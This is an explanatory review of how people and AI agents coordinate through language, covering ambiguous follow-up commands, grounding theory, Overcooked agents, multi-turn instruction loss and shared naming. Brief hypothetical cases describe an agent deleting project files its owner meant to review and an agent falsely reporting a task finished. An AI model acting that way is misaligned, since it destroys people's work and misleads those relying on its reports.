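# Language communication in human-AI teamwork: interpreting ambiguous commands and reporting progress

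## How people and AI agents coordinate a task through language

When a person and an AI agent work on the same task, they coordinate much of it in ordinary language. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as chopping vegetables in a video game, booking a flight, or writing and running software. Today agents usually run on a language model, a program that reads text and produces text in response. The human partner gives commands, the agent carries them out and reports its progress, and the partner relies on those reports.

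*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A person tells the agent, "Chop 3 tomatoes." The agent chops them and reports, "I've chopped 3." The person then says, "one more."

On its own, "one more" could refer to almost anything in a kitchen, such as an onion, a plate or a soup. A partner who remembers the exchange knows that it means a fourth chopped tomato. The opening command supplies the verb and the noun. The agent's report also helps, because it marks the first order as finished, so the new tomato is in addition to the three, and it makes chopped tomatoes the last thing either party mentioned. If the agent's latest message had been about a soup on the stove, "one more" might well have meant a second soup. If the person had said "one more" while the agent was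 silently starting on its third tomato, the agent would have had to guess whether the person wanted three in all or four.

The dialogue history is the record of what the two parties have said and done so far. "One more" is an elliptical command, which leaves out words that the listener must recover from context. The earlier phrase or event that supplies those words is the antecedent, here "Chop 3 tomatoes" and the chopping that followed. Once the listener finds the antecedent, the command may be completely clear. An underspecified instruction does not settle what to do, even in context. For example, remembering the conversation does not tell the agent how many tomatoes to chop when the instruction is "Chop some tomatoes", so the number stays open unless the soup orders on the screen determine it.

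### What a command leaves open

Short commands go wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes a command only leaves out words that the agent can recover from the record of earlier requests. If a player asks for two chopped onions and then says "Chop 1 more", the agent can tell that the player means an onion, as long as it has kept that record and finds the right request in it.

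In other cases the command is complete but has more than one possible meaning. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues imagine a user who asks a research assistant agent for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors may share. The agent could ask which one the user means, or it could pick the Peter Clark who works in the user's discipline or the one the user has cited before. If it picks without asking, it relies on what it knows about the user and can be wrong.

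A command can also be clearly worded and still leave out its purpose. In another scenario from Bansal and colleagues, a user gives an agent a destination, preferred airlines and meeting times for a business trip, but the agent plans a holiday, booking scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting venue, and guided tours. Each booking may match the request as worded. Similarly, an Overcooked player who says "the soup order is about to timeout" is stating a fact, and the agent has to infer that the player wants it to deal with the soup.

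A longer memory would resolve "one more". It would help identify the right Peter Clark if the user had cited one of them before, but it would help little with the business traveller's request unless earlier trips showed what such a trip is for. Real requests often combine these difficulties. Bansal and colleagues asked older versions of Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT to find recent papers citing a particular earlier paper. Copilot misread the request and returned links to the earlier paper itself. ChatGPT returned only two papers, although a few hundred cite the work. That answer was also poor, but the request had not specified how many papers would be enough or whether papers by the same authors counted.

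### Common ground and grounding

Bansal and colleagues treat this coordination as a problem of common ground, an idea they take from the psychology of conversation. Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share. Two cooks may each have noticed three chopped tomatoes on the counter, but neither can safely give a command that relies on them until each has reason to think the other has noticed too. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that every joint activity depends on such shared knowledge and that the parties must keep updating it. In their example, two people playing a piano duet need to have the same piece in mind and to keep time with each other from one bar to the next.

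Clark and Brennan call the updating of common ground "grounding". Uttering a sentence is not enough to add to the common ground. In a recorded conversation they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara had cleared up what she had heard. Each contribution therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance to B, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will recognise it as such. Understanding is never perfect, so the parties stop when they both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

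A listener can give evidence of understanding by acknowledging an utterance with a nod or an "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by taking the appropriate next step, such as answering a question. The last two explain why conversation does not become an endless series of confirmations, since neither adds a message that itself needs a reply. An agent that walks straight to the tomatoes after "Chop 3 tomatoes" gives much the same kind of evidence. If it stands still, the person has to wonder whether it missed the message, received it but could not interpret it, or understood it and is still computing.

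When the agent says "I've chopped 3", it repeats the number three, which gives the person a chance to catch a mistake. Clark and Brennan also describe a similar practice among callers to British directory enquiries, who repeated telephone numbers back over 70% of the time because they needed the exact number.

Because the criterion depends on the purpose, it also depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. Chopping an onion the wrong way wastes a few seconds. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that manages server storage and deletes old files, including project documents the owner had meant to review first. Instructions for managing the files therefore need to be clearer than instructions for chopping the onion.

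Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that people in conversation try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This principle of least collaborative effort replaced an older principle of least effort, which held that the speaker should say just enough for the listener to understand easily. Unlike the older principle, it explains why people under time pressure begin sentences badly and mend them, or offer a doubtful description in a questioning tone and let the listener correct it. Fixing a rough sentence takes the pair less work than composing a flawless one. The principle also explains why people say "one more" instead of "please chop one more tomato". Those two words take the speaker little effort, and the listener almost none if the tomatoes are fresh in both their minds.

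Some evidence suggests that speakers try to reduce their own effort more than the joint effort of speaker and listener. Davies (2006) derived hypotheses about task dialogues from both principles, coded the effort speakers put into their utterances, and found stronger statistical support for least individual effort than for least collaborative effort. If speakers mainly spare themselves, some of their commands will be shorter than the listener needs, so a designer cannot assume that the missing details were safe to omit.

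The theory of common ground describes people. When Bansal and colleagues apply the term to AI agents, they mean that the user and agent are operationally aligned, for instance about the state of the task and what is likely to happen next. They do not suggest that agents understand in a way similar to humans.

### How the history reaches a language model

An agent's dialogue history takes the form of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the person sends a message, the agent's software assembles a prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. The model then produces either a message for the person or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests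 a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the turn passes back to the person. A game agent needs a further layer because walking and chopping take many small movements. In Liu and colleagues' Hierarchical Language Agent, a language model picks an action such as "Chop Lettuce" and a script converts it into single steps up, down, left or right.

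The model can interpret follow-up commands in this arrangement because what they refer to appears earlier in the same prompt. In another of Bolin's examples, the agent has announced a new diagram of some software, and the person answers, "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." The model can connect the complaint to the right diagram because the prompt contains the original request, the edits and the agent's announcement. However, every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to represent it, and the model can no longer use omitted details to interpret later commands. Bansal and colleagues also describe the problem of having too much context. An agent that assists a scholar for years could draw on every paper, discussion and experiment they have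 shared, and it would have to find the few relevant to the current command.

### Overcooked as a testbed

Researchers use simplified versions of Overcooked to study coordination because the game forces two cooks to depend on each other under time pressure. An early research version had only one dish, onion soup. Liu and colleagues' version has three ingredients and four soups, which gives the players more to talk about. A cook must fetch the ingredients, chop them and combine them according to the recipe, then cook, plate and serve the soup. Chopping one vegetable takes eight actions, or about three seconds at the agent's normal pace of 2.5 actions a second, not counting walking. A soup cooks for 15 seconds. If it stays in the pot for another 25 seconds, it burns and sets the pot on fire, and someone has to put out the fire and throw the soup away.

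Orders arrive throughout a 100-second game, and three are normally open at once. Most have a 60-second time limit. The person and the agent share one score, which rises by 15 or 20 points for each soup served in time and falls by 5 for each expired order. They can talk throughout the game. The person either speaks during play or pauses the game to type, and the agent answers in text or speech.

The kitchen layout changes how much the person and the AI agent depend on each other. On a map called Partition, a barrier completely separates the two cooks, and only the person can reach the serving counter, so they have to cooperate on every order. A map called Quick raises the number of open orders to four and speeds up movement.

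The kitchen is useful for research on language because a misunderstanding loses points and seconds. Latency, the delay between a command and the agent's response, does too. Liu and colleagues note that calls to a large language model could take from seconds to minutes, and a correct reading of "one more" is of little use if it arrives after the order has expired. The kitchen is also a very simple setting. Liu and colleagues' agent has 21 actions to choose from, the menu never changes during play, and a mistake loses at most a soup. An agent that reliably interprets "one more" among tomatoes and onions has far fewer ways to be wrong than an agent in an office or a large body of code.

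### Delegated work

In much of the work that people now give to agents, the person describes a task and does something else while the agent carries it out, as when a developer asks for a new feature. Coding is the best-documented case. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analyzed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week.

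The time an AI agent works without human input varies widely. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn of Claude Code from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. According to The Decoder, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, short enough for the developer to sit and watch. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

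Some developers now let agents work unattended overnight. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. One session acted as manager. For each feature, it started a new agent, which wrote a plan and built the feature once the manager approved the plan. The agent supplied tests and a screen recording to show that the feature worked. Two AI reviewers checked the change, and the manager merged it after the agent had fixed the problems they found. Blahunka measured that the model was working for only 26% of the time, so a faster model would have helped far less than it would in a real-time game such as Overcooked.

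Clark and Brennan's framework helps explain how the two settings differ. It compares media by whether the parties share a place, see each other, receive messages as they are produced, and can reread them. Face-to-face talk has all of these features except rereading. Email allows rereading but almost none of the others, and it also lets the sender revise a message before sending it. The kitchen is close to face-to-face talk, and an overnight coding run is closer to email. Brennan observes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that parties who are apart tend to ground larger instalments at a time, because each exchange takes more effort.

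Larger instalments let a misreading affect more work before the person can correct it. In the kitchen, the person sees the agent reach for an onion and can say "no, tomatoes" within a second or two. A coding agent, as Bolin notes, might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and all of them may rest on the same misreading. The person then discovers the mistake from the report or by checking the work, which can take considerable effort. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a 100-page literature survey, whose reader would have to check for missing papers and invented references.

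Accurate reporting matters more when the person is away. If a kitchen agent says it has chopped three tomatoes but has chopped only two, a person in the room can glance at the counter and correct the count before saying "one more". A developer who is away may read that the new sign-up page is finished and type "now do the same for the login page", relying on the report for what "the same" means. If the sign-up page does not work, the developer has told the agent to repeat the fault.

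## Resolving short follow-up commands from the dialogue history

To carry out a follow-up like "one more" or "now do the same for the login page", an agent has to turn it into a command that makes sense without the rest of the conversation. The agent detects that something is missing, finds the antecedent, fills the gap, checks the result against the current state of the task, and passes the full command to the part of the system that acts. A language model may do all five steps in one call without writing any of them down, but a mistake at any step can produce the wrong action.

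### From "one more" to "chop one tomato"

"One more" is easy to recognize as incomplete because it has no verb or noun, and "more" refers to an earlier quantity. A follow-up is harder to recognize when it is a grammatical sentence. "Use t-SNE instead" has a verb and an object, but it makes sense only as a change to an earlier request. An agent can also mistake a new request for a follow-up. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, examined logs of real conversations with chatbots and found that 36.4% of users' later messages were self-contained. Adding earlier details to those messages could introduce errors into commands that were already complete.

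*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides a test for this step, using 1,661 snapshots of conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time. Each snapshot is labeled to show whether the user has given enough information to answer. In 21% of the conversations, the user supplies everything early on, so a model cannot score well just by assuming that early messages are incomplete. The labels had to be corrected because human reviewers found that the first version counted some details as essential when they only confirmed a default, which a listener may assume without being told.

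Once the agent detects that "one more" lacks a verb and a noun, it looks for an earlier command or event that could supply them. "Chop 3 tomatoes" supplies both, and the agent's own report, "I've chopped 3", refers to the same event.

The agent fills the gap by copying "chop" and "tomato" from the earlier command and replacing three with one. Other follow-ups copy different parts of the earlier command. Liu and colleagues tested their Overcooked agent with commands such as "Chop it again" after "Chop 2 Onions". The natural reading keeps the number as well, so the agent should chop two more. "Cut more!" after "Cut one lettuce" keeps the verb and the noun but gives no number, so how many to cut is still unclear even after the agent has found the right earlier command.

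The agent then checks whether it can carry out "chop one tomato" in the current kitchen. It needs a tomato and a free chopping board, and it must have finished the first three. If the command is impossible, the agent may have picked the wrong antecedent. This check should not be too strict, because a person may want a chopped tomato that no current order calls for. Liu and colleagues instructed their model to put the person's request ahead of the order list.

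Finally, the agent passes on the full command, and its wording matters most when the component that carries it out has not seen the conversation. Liu and colleagues tell their model that its output goes to "a downstream AI without access to human message history", so the model must turn a message like "Chop 4 more" into an instruction to chop a named vegetable four times.

### When the latest candidate is the wrong one

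The simplest way to find an antecedent is to take the most recent thing that fits. This works for "one more" but fails in an exchange from *F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI companion for a shooter game. A player sends the companion to a motel, tells it to come back, and then says, "Go to the place I just asked you to go," meaning the motel.

The command doesn't say where to go, and the dialogue history contains two possible places, the motel and the player's own position. The player's position is the more recent, because it was the destination of "Come back". If the agent uses that position, the full command is "go to the player". Checking this against the present state shows that the companion is already beside the player, so the command would achieve nothing. The motel is therefore the better reading. The player's choice of words also supports it, because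 "go" suits a trip away from the speaker, while "come" suits a return. In Wei and colleagues' example, the companion goes to the motel.

The game state will not always resolve the ambiguity. If the player had run ahead while the companion was returning, "go to the player" would be a sensible order again, and the agent could rely only on the wording.

Recency is still a useful guide. Huang and colleagues found that about 40% of user messages either stood alone or depended only on the exchange immediately before, while the rest depended on something older. Yet when they gave models only the last exchange, the answers were often about as good as with the full conversation. This may be because replies tend to repeat what earlier messages settled, so the last exchange can include older information.

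### Three ways to carry the history forward

A designer can give the acting model the whole conversation, keep a structured record of it, or have a model rewrite each follow-up as a full command.

Giving the model the whole conversation is the simplest option, and nothing is lost as long as it fits in the context window. But the model can wrongly reuse old material in new work. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map, and later writes "use t-SNE instead", a different method. With its earlier code in the prompt, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the prompt left out its earlier reply.

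Deleting the agent's replies doesn't always work, because some follow-ups refer to them. Another user in the same logs asks for citations and then complains, "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the agent's list. Huang and colleagues got their best results by keeping the user's messages and shortening each of the agent's earlier replies to one sentence. Another language model, acting as judge, often rated the answers this produced as good as or better than those written with the full history. Removing all of the history made the answers much worse.

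A structured record stores the state of the work under fixed headings. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes such a record for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older part and lists goals, constraints, decisions, completed and failed work, the current state and open items. The summary separates actions the agent issued from effects it observed, so an export command does not count as a saved file. It also leaves out old screen coordinates, because a button may have moved. In the kitchen, a similar record could hold "chop tomatoes, three requested, three seen on the counter", and that entry would show what "one more" refers to. But someone has to choose the headings in advance, and a record that held only the companion's latest destination would have lost the motel.

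Rewriting produces a command that a model or script can follow without the dialogue history, and that a person can read and check. But if the rewritten command is wrong, the component that executes it cannot detect the error.

| Method | What the acting model receives after "one more" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Every message and result so far, then "one more" | Old details can leak into the new task |
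| Structured record | Last task, amount and status, then "one more" | Anything without a heading disappears |
| Rewriting | "Chop one tomato" | The acting model cannot detect a misreading |

### The Hierarchical Language Agent

Liu and colleagues' Hierarchical Language Agent is an early example of rewriting in a real-time game. It combines two kinds of language model because the 2023 models capable enough to interpret "one more" were too slow to play Overcooked, and those fast enough to play often misread the command.

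The player's command goes to two models at once. The slower and more capable one is GPT-3.5, which Liu and colleagues call the Slow Mind. It uses the new command, the current soup orders and the player's earlier requests to infer the player's intention, which it writes out in full. Until that arrives, the Fast Mind, a compressed version of Llama2-13B, chooses actions such as "Chop Tomato" from the player's raw words. It then switches to the inferred intention. A script moves the character according to the chosen action. The Slow Mind also checks from time to time whether the agent has completed the command.

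The agent chooses among the available actions with a formula:

log U(a|s) ∝ log P(a|s) + αV(a|s)

Here s is the state of the game and a is a possible action. P(a|s) is the probability the fast model assigns to the action. The designers set V(a|s) by hand to reflect how much the action helps with the open orders, and α controls how much V(a|s) counts. The agent takes the action with the highest U. α is small while a command is unfinished and grows once the slow model judges the command complete.

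Suppose the player wants one more chopped tomato that no order needs, while an order is waiting for its soup to be cooked. The hand-set values are 0 for chopping the tomato and 0.54 for cooking the soup. For illustration, suppose the fast model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. With α at 1, chopping scores −0.51 and cooking −1.07, so the agent follows the player. With α at 3, chopping still scores −0.51 but cooking rises to 0.01, so the agent cooks the soup. A small α keeps the agent following the player rather than the order list, and a larger one later lets it return to useful work on its own.

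To measure latency, Liu and colleagues sent the agent 15 messages at 20-second intervals, including "Chop 2 more" and "Cook it again". The full agent took 1.07 seconds on average to choose its first action. A version without the slow model took 2.30 seconds because the fast model also had to write the chat messages, and a version without the fast model took 4.16 seconds. In the full agent, the slow model inferred the intention in 0.74 seconds on average, so its answer often arrived at about the time the first action was ready.

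An agent that starts acting on the raw command may choose a different action once the intention has been inferred. In games with human players, the fast model's first choice matched its later choice from the inferred intention 88% of the time in practice rounds and 84% in scored rounds, so the two differed about one time in seven. These figures measure agreement with the slow model's interpretation, which could itself be wrong.

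#### The command test

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent on ten commands with a stated quantity, such as "Chop two onions", ten hints, such as "Bob Soup is about to timeout!", and ten ambiguous references, such as "One more please". The agent tried each command five times and passed if it succeeded at least three times within 60 seconds. A failed command counted as 60 seconds in the average time.

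| Version | Quantity | Hints | Ambiguous reference | Average time, ambiguous reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 27.8 s |
| Slow model alone | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 39.6 s |
| Fast model alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50.2 s |
| Without intention reasoning | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40.5 s |

All four versions kept the script that moves the character. A version without it passed no commands at all.

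The fast model alone passed only three of the ten ambiguous references, although its prompt included the player's past commands, so access to the history was evidently not enough. This version also lacked the completion check and had to write its own messages, so the comparison does not isolate the interpretation of commands. Swapping one model at a time gives a cleaner comparison, and there the quality of the slow model, which interpreted the commands, made the difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fast model with a smaller one, the pass rate on ambiguous references stayed at 0.70. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama2-70B as the slow model, it fell to 0.40.

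The full agent scored 0.70 and the version without intention reasoning scored 0.60, a difference of one command, which is too small to show that the reasoning stage improves understanding. Its effect on speed is clearer. Excluding failures, which each counted as 60 seconds, ambiguous references took about 14 seconds on average with the reasoning stage and about 28 without it.

The "ambiguous reference" score also mixes two tasks. Six of the ten commands, such as "one more", depend on an earlier command. The other four, such as "Cook the second order now!", depend on the order list. Liu and colleagues describe two of the full agent's three failures, and both are among the six that need the dialogue history, so the agent passed at most four of those six.

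In one of the failures, the player said "Cook david soup once" and then "Help me with that again". The slow model rewrote this as a request for one Bob Soup and one Alice Soup. The experimenters had kept David Soup off the order list, so the model may have chosen soups from that list instead of using the earlier command. In the other, the player said "Cook 2 cathy soup" and then "Can you do it again?", and the slow model inferred no request. Even when Liu and colleagues supplied the correct intention by hand, the fast model wasted time on unnecessary actions and missed the 60-second limit.

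### Later designs for real-time games

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, argue against using a small language model for the fast part. They had language models of various sizes play a harder version of Overcooked alone. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters responded quickly but scored almost no points, while more capable models often acted too late. All scored lower than a finite-state machine, a program that moves between fixed states according to rules.

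Their own system, DPT-Agent, uses such a program as its fast part. The program keeps choosing actions without waiting for a language model to reply. Meanwhile, a language model reads the game history, describes the human partner's habits and likely plans, and writes guidelines for the agent. Each description builds on the previous one. Another model call turns the description and guidelines into code that changes the program's rules.

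DPT-Agent solves the latency problem more thoroughly than the Hierarchical Language Agent does, but its published design has no step for working out what "one more" refers to. It instead infers what the partner wants from what the partner does, so that it can cooperate without instructions. For example, it might learn that a partner keeps running out of chopped tomatoes.

F.A.C.U.L., the shooter-game companion, takes spoken commands and has a separate step for detecting those its smaller language model can't handle. This model, with 104 million parameters, splits each command into actions and targets and gives a confidence score. If confidence is high, the companion acts on the result; otherwise, it sends the command to a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes a short program of moves. Wei and colleagues trained the small model to lower its confidence on commands it could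 not handle, including those that depend on context or refer back to something, by penalising it for favouring any one interpretation.

The test covered 2,550 commands from 100 game sessions. An ordinary small model passed 229 commands to the larger one, and the pair interpreted 83.1% correctly. After the special training, the small model passed on 402, and accuracy rose to 88.6%. The ordinary model had evidently acted on some wrong interpretations because it was confident in them. Sending every command to the larger model raised accuracy to 90.8% but took much more computation.

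The complete system, which also has to find the right object in the game world, reached 87.2% accuracy with a latency of about 613 milliseconds. A version that used the larger model for every command responded just as quickly but could handle only 210 commands a second, compared with 916 for the complete system. Using the larger model for only some commands therefore mainly saves computing power. Wei and colleagues do not give a separate score for commands that depend on the dialogue history. The motel exchange is a success they chose to present, so it does not show how often the companion gets such commands right.

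### Instructions spread over many messages

Tests outside games have used far more commands. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

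When Laban and colleagues split instructions over several messages, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The test covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When all the pieces came in a single message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. Splitting the instructions had therefore lost little information, and the drop came from spreading the pieces over several messages. Even two messages were enough to lower performance.

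The models' best attempts at a task declined by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the models answering too early, making assumptions about missing details and then building on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

In these conversations, the simulated user builds up a single request that is incomplete until the end, whereas "one more" starts a new task that refers to a finished one. Laban and colleagues note that models do better when a conversation consists of separate subtasks. Their results therefore apply better to a developer describing a feature bit by bit than to a cook asking for another tomato.

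Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. GPT-4o scored 90.9 on four of the tasks when one message contained all the information and 59.1 when the information was spread over several messages. Repeating all the earlier information in each new message raised the score to 65.3. A single recap at the end raised it to 76.6, but using one in a real conversation would require predicting which message will be the last.

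*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test to compare ways of handling the history. The paper's system puts a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete request, which is all the assistant receives. With GPT-4o-mini, the average score was 53.6 with the whole history, 54.7 with a summary, 56.5 with a memory system that retrieved relevant facts, and 73.9 with the mediator. The model scored 86.9 when it had the full instruction from the start. GPT-5.2, a more capable model, scored above 90 with the full instruction, 48.5 when the instruction was spread across turns, and 72.6 when the mediator was added.

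This strongly supports rewriting, though the test favors the method. The mediator works from rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the original complete instructions. One rule is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. This makes sense when the replies are mostly premature guesses, but it would fail for the user who wrote "The second one is not working", and it would leave out the agent's report that three tomatoes were done.

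Liu, Zhu and colleagues also argue that better training alone cannot close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of many real requests, but in this test the user has supplied everything by the last message. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) show in *Found in Conversation* that training can close most of the gap. They first taught small models to wait or ask for missing details. They then trained each model against a copy of itself. The copy received the full instruction in a single message, the model received it in pieces, and training pushed the model's final answers towards the copy's. On the maths task, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

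Newer models' performance still drops without such training. Li, Li and colleagues ran the test on five models in September 2026 (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, an older and smaller model.

They then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average score by only 0.027, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by 0.223 when the model had to issue commands to other software and fell by 0.133 when it had to write code, perhaps because a programmer's next request often builds on the code already written. When Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time, the reply's distance from the final message was almost unrelated to whether blanking it helped. An agent therefore cannot decide which of its earlier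 replies to keep just by counting back from the latest command.

### When the history has been summarised

Once software such as Codex has summarised a long conversation, a follow-up may refer to something the summary left out. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the software writes the summary before the next request arrives, so it cannot select the details that request will need. Later summaries build on earlier ones and can only lose more detail. If the summary of a cooking session records only that "the vegetables are ready", the software cannot infer from it which vegetable "one more" refers to.

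*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured what summaries lost in 44 real coding sessions. Users had stated 269 constraints before the summaries, and about 81% survived. The summaries lost only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing feature requirement from the code it has already written, but the code does not show that the user asked it to leave a certain file untouched. A developer who types "now do the same for the login page" probably expects the earlier prohibitions to apply there too, but these are among the details most likely to have been lost.

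A summary can also change a request without dropping it. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary turns this into a plan to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sends every title in the user's notes. The agent's later steps follow correctly from the summary, so they don't reveal the mistake. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant agent, warns that such errors compound and become impossible to repair once the original history is gone.

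The proposed remedies keep some link to the original words. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* uses a second model to compare each entry in a new summary with passages from the conversation and remove entries that those passages do not support. NorthCUA keeps the most recent actions and their results in the prompt in full instead of summarizing them, and it attaches references that let the agent look up the source of older entries. The agent could then usually find what "one more" refers to in the recent exchange, but it would need the references for "do the same as last week."

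## Building shared names and shorthand over repeated exchanges

People who work together for a while shorten the names of things as well as their commands. A cook who starts by asking for "the soup with the lettuce and the tomato" may be asking for "the green one" ten minutes later. Both cooks have to remember using that name for the soup, because the words alone don't identify it. To understand "one more green one," the partner also has to remember the last order.

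### The matching task

Psychologists study this shortening with a matching task. In the version Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used, two students sat on either side of a screen, each with a copy of the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked and did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

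One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round this became "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth it was "the ice skater". Across eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth.

The short name saves effort because the pair has already worked out what it refers to. In the first round, the director has to find a description, the matcher has to compare it with the cards, and they have to revise it if it fails. The share of placements that took only a simple description followed by an "okay" rose from 18% in the first round to 84% by the sixth.

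Matchers help create the names. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) gives an example in which a director describes a figure as someone who seems to be climbing stairs, and the matcher asks whether there is a diamond on the right side. The pair used 54 words to settle on the figure. They needed 11 in the third round and only four in the sixth, including "stair climber" and the matcher's "okay".

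Psychologists call this convergence on the same words lexical entrainment, and the agreement behind it a conceptual pact. A pact is specific to the pair who made it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark gave directors a new matcher after six rounds and counted the words again. Directors went from 8 words per figure back up to 30 when the new matcher knew nothing of the earlier conversation, but only from 9 to 15 when the matcher had sat beside them and seen the cards. They needed 46 when the matcher had overheard everything but could not see the figures, so hearing the names was little use without seeing what they referred to.

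### People and AI models as director and matcher

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran the task with people and AI models in every combination of roles. The AI was GPT-5.2, used as a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The director described 12 baskets, and the matcher had to pick them out from a set of 18. The partners typed to each other and kept the same roles for four rounds. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers told the model to be "concise but informative" and included everything both partners had written in its prompt.

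| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| Person and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) | −129 (not significant) |
| AI and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25 (not significant) |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11 (not significant) |

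Only the human pairs became more accurate while also using fewer words. The AI pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round, and their word count changed little over the four rounds (1,355, 1,403, 1,422 and 1,384). Their accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, 84% and then 77%.

Accuracy fell most steeply when an AI directed a person. At a loss of 15 points per round, it would drop from 85% to about 40% by the fourth round. Human matchers in these pairs rated how much the collaboration improved at 2.12 on a 5-point scale, compared with 4.88 among matchers with a human director.

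Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher used the most words. The directors' descriptions were only about 100 words longer per round than those of directors with a human matcher, so much of the remaining difference probably came from checking. Human matchers mostly replied "done" or "got it", while AI matchers tended to repeat the whole description and ask for confirmation, even when only one basket could fit it.

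Lost names do not explain all of the fall in accuracy. After the first round, the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The first study also did not show the model the images from earlier rounds again, as some of the same researchers, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), point out in a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. A person could have remembered the baskets, but the model had only the old descriptions, much like the bystander who had heard the names but not seen the figures.

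### Helpers and workers, with and without a shared view

In the kitchen, a person can often see whether the agent has understood. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much seeing this helps. They paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, an older model, on a puzzle. A helper who could see the finished pattern told a worker which four of 24 patterned pieces to use and where to put them. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more with the same pieces in different arrangements, so names from one puzzle were useful in the next.

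Half of the participants were helpers and half were workers. In half of the sessions, the helper received a picture of the worker's board whenever the worker sent a message. In the other half, the pair communicated only in words. Each combination of role and view had ten people.

Pairs got significantly more puzzles exactly right with the shared view, but they did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next in either condition. The amount they wrote depended on who was helping:

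| Helper | Words over the four puzzles, shared view | Words over the four puzzles, no shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Fell significantly | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 | No significant change | Fell significantly |

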